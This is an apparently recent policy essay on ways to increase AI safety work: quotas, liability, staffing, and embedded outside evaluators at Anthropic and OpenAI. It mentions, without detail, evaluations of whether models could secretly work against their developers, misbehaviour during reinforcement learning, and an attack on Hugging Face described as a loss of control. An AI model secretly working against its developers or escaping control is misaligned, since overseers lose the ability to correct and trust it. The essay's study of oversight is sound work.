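A government could instead require labs to do more safety work. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project proposed in 2026 that labs devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to transparent safety research. It also proposed limits on which models labs may use for research and a monthly ceiling on risk, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

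That paper's starting split gives 50% to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, so safety gets an eleventh of the research total. Raising that to a third would be a big change. To do it without taking anything from customers, the lab would have to cut capability research to about 37% and raise safety research to 18%. By the paper's formula, capability research would run about 14% slower. If the lab took the whole increase from customers instead, safety research would need 25%, leaving customers with 20% and cutting the value of their service by a third.

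The lab could meet the quota more cheaply by relabeling just over a quarter of its capability research as safety research, without changing what anyone does. It could do this without lying, because training a coding agent to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes the agent both safer and easier to sell.

Economists have measured relabelling in ordinary research. China gave companies a lower tax rate if they spent more than a set share of their sales on research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending that companies reported. The policy also produced some real research, so a safety quota might produce some real safety work. But Chinese tax inspectors could check a company's accounts, whereas labs don't yet keep the accounts that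 a safety audit would need.

An auditor could enforce a minimum share for customers more easily than one for safety, because cloud providers can tell whether a computing job is training a model or running one. The word "transparent" in the AI Futures Project's proposal may make the safety share easier to enforce, because if only published work counts, other researchers can judge whether it is really about safety. But labs would then get no credit for safety work they have good reason to keep secret, such as ways of detecting people who want to build weapons.

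Even if labs meet a safety quota honestly, it could achieve less than intended if they remain free to race, because in Gan's race model labs speed up when their safety share rises.

### Liability

Courts can discourage harm by making labs pay for the harm they cause, which doesn't require anyone to define safety research. A lab that expects to pay for accidents can decide for itself whether to hire researchers, delay a release or buy better security. Liability is less of a deterrent against the worst harms, because the damages would bankrupt any lab before it could pay them in full.

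Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When a smaller accident reveals that a system could have caused a catastrophe, courts would make the company pay damages for that risk too. If an accident did £1 million of damage but had a one in a thousand chance of doing £10 billion, the court might add £10 million to the damages. The difficulty is that someone has to estimate that probability.

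A lawsuit against OpenAI may show how heavily courts will penalize labs for safety failures. California sued the company in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the state wins substantial penalties, labs will have a financial reason to prevent failures well short of catastrophe.

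### Moving people to where they are needed

The AI Security Institute already pays a supplement to attract technical staff. In 2025, the most senior of its standard technical jobs paid £145,000, with a base salary of about £69,000 and a "technical talent allowance" of about £76,000. Matching the bottom of Anthropic's London range would cost another £105,000 per person. For 50 researchers, that would be at least £5.25 million a year, less than a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund.

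The government could afford the supplement, but ministers may not want to defend paying dozens of researchers more than the prime minister. Anthropic could also raise its offers, and the supplement would not match the shares that Anthropic gives its staff. The supplement would still appeal to people who want to work for the institute but can't quite afford to.

A secondment avoids some of these problems. Suppose a lab lends a researcher to the institute for a year, keeps paying her, and lets her shares continue to vest. She would lose nothing, whereas resigning for that year would have cost her $0.8 million in the earlier example of an equity grant. However, she would be helping to test models from an industry in which she owns a stake. The institute could keep her away from her own employer's models, but rival labs are unlikely to want her examining theirs.

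America restricts such loans. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some non-profit groups lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years at a time, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can't use it. Even loans from non-profit groups can look like lobbying. In 2023, Politico reported critics' concerns about AI policy fellows placed in Congress and federal agencies through Horizon, a group funded by Open Philanthropy.

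Funders can also tie a grant to one host institution. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Tied grants work best for hosts like this, with willing researchers but little money. However, the funder needs to know where people would do the most good, and choosing the wrong host may be worse than giving everyone the same subsidy.

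### Whether to pay for safety staff at a wealthy lab

If Xu is right that some labs need more safety researchers, a foundation could pay for them, but the labs may respond by hiring fewer with their own money.

Suppose each safety researcher costs a lab $1 million a year. The first is worth nearly $2 million a year to the lab, and each additional one is worth $25,000 less than the one before, so the lab hires 40. If a foundation then pays for ten, the lab still wants only 40 in total, so it pays for 30 itself and saves $10 million a year, and no extra safety research gets done.

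The foundation could instead pay 20% of the cost of every safety researcher. The lab would then hire 48 instead of 40, and the foundation would spend $9.6 million to add eight researchers whose full cost is $8 million. Paying 20% only for researchers beyond the first 40 would add the same eight for $1.6 million. But the foundation would have to know that the lab would otherwise stop at 40, and the lab has an incentive to claim that it would have stopped at 30.

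The US research tax credit had a version of this problem after 1981. It rewarded companies for spending more than their average over the previous three years, so extra spending in one year reduced the credit in the next three.

Evidence from other industries suggests that displacement depends on how easily a company can raise money. Scott Wallsten (2000) found that small firms receiving American research grants cut their own research spending by a dollar for every dollar they received. Sabrina Howell (2017) studied similar grants from the Department of Energy and found that an early one roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. These grants seem to have helped young firms prove that an idea worked. A company that has just sold $81 billion of shares doesn't need that help, so displacement seems likely at a frontier lab, although nobody has measured it for safety staff.

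A grant to a lab may still be worthwhile if it buys something other than staff. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. A funder today could pay for work that the lab wouldn't otherwise do, such as preparing a safety tool for rival labs. Paying the salary of someone the lab was already trying to hire would be harder to justify.

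### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Such arrangements give some safety researchers access to a lab's internal information without making them employees.

Anthropic has moved faster than OpenAI. METR's team at Anthropic had started by 15 October, when the company announced it in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The start date for one of them, Apollo Research, was still unknown that day, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

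| Lab | Evaluator | People or duration | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people | Level of risk, incidents and company practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Not given | Review of a risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons |
| Anthropic | Faculty (part of Accenture) | Not given | Model tests, including simulated attacks |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against developers |
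| OpenAI | METR | Not given | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Not given | Inspecting and correcting models during training |

The evaluators' funding varies. METR states in *Featured Research* that it takes no compensation for its evaluations, though labs give it access and let it use their models for free. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while the non-profit groups Anthropic has discussed pilots with would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. It is unclear who pays OpenAI's other three assessors.

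Accenture's role fits badly with Anthropic's own standard that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in a lab should have no other significant business with it.

Evaluators answer to their own organisations, but the labs, rather than a regulator, choose them and set the terms. Anthropic is developing a level of access between SecureBio's and METR's, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). Evaluators with that access will, like METR, be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

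OpenAI's terms are tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and that no assessor can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams too.

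Apollo can't publish something it learned from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes all four projects but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. None of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

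An earlier METR project gives some idea of what inside access can achieve. METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, an unwelcome finding for a company calling for a slowdown. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

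Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other labs go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

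### Whether embedding drains the independent groups

In the Global Security Mag article *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects reading alone to take up most of their time. Evaluators can hand some of the reading to AI agents, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, but those investigators found that the agents had much worse judgement than people.

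Six people are still a large share of the technical staff at the groups that supply them. McAleese counted 31 technical FTEs at METR and 19 at Apollo in September 2025, so six would be about a fifth of METR's total and almost a third of Apollo's. Both groups may have grown since, so the shares are probably smaller now.

The staff remain METR employees, so the independent sector hasn't lost them as it would have if Anthropic had hired them, but it does lose the other work they would have done. If they would have tested models already on sale, moving them inside a lab is probably a gain, because outsiders have found it harder to get access than to come up with tests. However, their colleagues can't learn much from them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

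A lab could do more damage by buying an evaluator. The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Funders can make such offers easier to refuse by funding evaluators for several years at a time. Rules can also stop evaluators from joining a lab soon after assessing it, and OpenAI's protocols include a section on such cooling-off periods.

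### Helping findings spread

Besides exchanging papers, labs could report accidents to one another, pool computing power for safety tests, and build shared models to test their methods on, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests. Labs and philanthropists have already set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research through the Frontier Model Forum. A shared fund gives labs less reason to wait for others to pay, as in the £6 million example, because no lab has to pay for everyone.

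Two American laws could serve as models for a competition exemption. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 lets companies register a joint research project, after which a competitor who sues them can generally recover only its actual losses, not triple that amount. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that exchanged information about attacks. A similar law for AI would reassure cautious lawyers, but it wouldn't give a lab any reason to share a finding that helps it compete. Anthropic's redactions had nothing to do with competition law.

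Governments can also require disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The reports go to officials, so other labs learn only what the state passes on. Funders can more simply make publication a condition of a grant, but this works only for research that doesn't depend on a lab's secrets.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Evidence | Main weakness |
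|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and fellowships | Too little safety work | They have paid for many projects, but nobody knows how many would have happened anyway | Grantees often lack access to the newest models |
| Quotas | Too little safety work | Models of AI labs, and a Chinese tax rule for research | Labs can relabel existing work |
| Liability | Too little safety work | Lawsuits have begun, with effects still unknown | A lab can't pay for a catastrophe |
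| Pay supplements | People in the wrong places | The AI Security Institute has recruited with them | Labs can outbid them and offer shares |
| Secondments | People in the wrong places | Governments use them, but rarely for this purpose | Conflicts of interest |
| Tied grants | People in the wrong places | One helped to start a centre at Berkeley | A wealthy host may cut its own spending |
| Embedded evaluators | People in the wrong places, and findings that don't spread | METR published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic | The lab controls access and redactions |
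| Agreed sharing and legal exemptions | Findings that don't spread | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 | Permission to share is not a reason to share |

### The view that only slower development would be enough

Some people think none of these remedies could work in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody is close to knowing how to control superhuman AI, and that governments should stop its development by treaty. On this view, moving a researcher from Anthropic to DeepMind, or doubling the number at both, would make little difference.

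The choice between adding safety researchers and slowing capability research depends largely on whether extra people can replace extra time. Suppose making a system safe takes five experiments that each take a year and build on the result of the one before, and a dangerous system will exist in three years. A thousand more researchers couldn't finish the work in time, but a two-year delay would make that possible. If the five experiments could run at the same time, more researchers would be enough without any delay. Real research includes both kinds of work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* similarly concludes that if much safety progress comes with time whether or not a lab pays for it, slowing capability research achieves more and extra computing power for safety achieves less.

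METR's estimate strengthens the case for delay, because training a new researcher takes years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz extrapolates naively from the estimate and concludes that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help. He also lists reasons it could take longer, and notes that governments could stop the labs or the labs could stop themselves. If he is right about the timing, a student awarded a doctoral scholarship today would finish training too late to help, but an evaluator who starts work next month might still be useful.

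Delay alone isn't enough either, because somebody has to use the extra time. Amodei wants labs to spend it on safety research, which would make grants and better placement of researchers more valuable during a slowdown. A foundation can't impose a slowdown, but it can fund research on monitoring AI chips so that governments could check whether labs and other countries were keeping to an agreement.
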